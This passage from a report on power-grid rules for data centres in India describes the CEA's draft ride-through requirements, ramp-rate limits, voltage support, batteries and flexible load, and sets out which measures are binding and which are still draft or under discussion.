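There is little evidence yet of how well ride-through rules work for data centers. Texas has had one since 1 August 2026, but the first sites built to it were only about to open in November, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper runs ON.energy, which has a commercial interest in the subject. PJM expects national requirements in the US in 2027.

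India's experience with wind and solar farms shows that a rule alone isn't enough. These farms already had to ride through faults, yet Das reports that most of the 68 disturbances involved plants in Rajasthan and Gujarat that did not comply. Under the draft, the transmission utility or distribution company would check a data center before connecting it, and the CEA could later order it off the grid until it complied. Every five years, owners would also have to test the computer models of their equipment, which planners use to predict what a fault will do.

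Savalia says that some data centers need only new settings to comply, while others need new software from their suppliers or design changes that take years. Some existing sites can't comply at all. This is less of a problem in India than in Virginia, because developers have yet to build most of the forecast capacity.

### Limits on ramps

The CEA's draft would also limit how fast a large consumer can change its load, to 10% a minute, or 20% when the grid operator requests the change. Without such a request, a 1 GW campus could add or drop at most 100 MW a minute. The fall from 500 MW to 100 MW shown in the slides would take eight minutes, which gives many power plants time to respond.

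The limit of 10% a minute would also help after an outage, when a gigawatt of demand returning all at once could cause a second disturbance. But the CEA would need to clarify how the limit fits with the one-second recovery after a fault, which is far faster.

The draft limit's effect on power swings from AI training depends on how the CEA measures the change in load. A load that drops by 30% and recovers within a second would break a limit applied second by second, but would show no change if operators compare readings taken a minute apart. The draft's chapter on large consumers has no separate limit on swings at the frequencies where the grid resonates. Choukse and colleagues recommend one, and some utilities may cap the share of a load's variation that falls within a critical range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz.

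### Equipment and flexible computing

A STATCOM is an electronic device that raises or lowers the local voltage within a fraction of a second. A synchronous condenser is a large spinning machine that does the same, and its momentum also slows changes in frequency. Neither can stop a badly set UPS from disconnecting. The voltage dips in Virginia lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the CEA's draft allows a STATCOM up to 30 milliseconds to respond. Such equipment would be more useful just after the dip, when it could limit the rise in voltage and might prevent a second wave of disconnections.

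Some STATCOMs include batteries and can smooth power as well as voltage. According to the Asia Clean Energy Forum slides, a typical American unit of 115 megavolt-amperes uses half of its capacity for power, or about 57 MW. If 100,000 H100 chips calculate 80% of the time, their load falls about 53 MW below its average during each pause, so one unit could just cover the drop. This estimate is based on design figures rather than measurements from an operating campus.

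The slides also recommend on-site batteries that hold at least 200 MWh and respond within 100 milliseconds. At the recommended discharge time of 30 to 60 minutes, a 200 MWh battery would deliver 200 to 400 MW, less than half the load of a 1 GW campus. It could smooth swings in power demand during training and slow the ramps at the start and end of a job, but it could replace only part of the load if the whole campus disconnected.

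Flexible computing means delaying or slowing work when the grid is under strain. The draft would have data centers of 50 MW or more accept signals from grid operators, and it appears to require that they be able to cut their load to 40% of capacity. At 20% of capacity a minute, a campus running at full capacity would need three minutes, which is too slow for a fault but fast enough for an evening shortage. If India had 17 GW of data centers running at 65%, cutting them to 40% would free about 4 GW, roughly the shortage on the night of 25 April 2026.

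### What is binding in India

The current connection standards date from 2007 and were amended in 2013 and 2019, according to Power Line's *Getting Future Ready* (2026). The CEA issued the draft to replace them on 31 July 2026 and took comments until 2 September, according to SolarQuarter's *CEA Proposes New 2026 Grid Connectivity Technical Standards For Power Sector Entities* (2026). It has apparently not issued a final version.

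| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ride-through for wind and solar plants | Binding |
| Ride-through for data centers of 50 MW or more | Draft |
| Limit on load changes of 10% a minute | Draft |
| Ability to cut load to 40% and follow operators' signals | Draft |
| Voltage support from data centers | Draft |
| One hour's notice before large computing jobs | Discussed |
| Minimum size for on-site batteries | Discussed |
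| Duty to pay for or provide reserve power | Discussed |

The draft on voltage support would require data centers to help raise or lower the grid's voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power equal to about a third of their rated capacity. They would have to do this even when their servers draw no power, so some companies may need to install devices called STATCOMs on site.

The India Smart Grid Forum proposed the notice period and battery size, and Saxena has called for the duty on reserves. The Indian Express reported in July that the Ministry of Power has been discussing grid balancing with state utilities and developers. In October, Jitin Prasada said that the government was also working on a dedicated data center policy (Keshari, 2026, *Electricity data sharing framework to launch this month*). Google's first buildings in Visakhapatnam are due in late 2028, so a rule introduced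 much later than 2027 could require the company to change equipment it has already installed.
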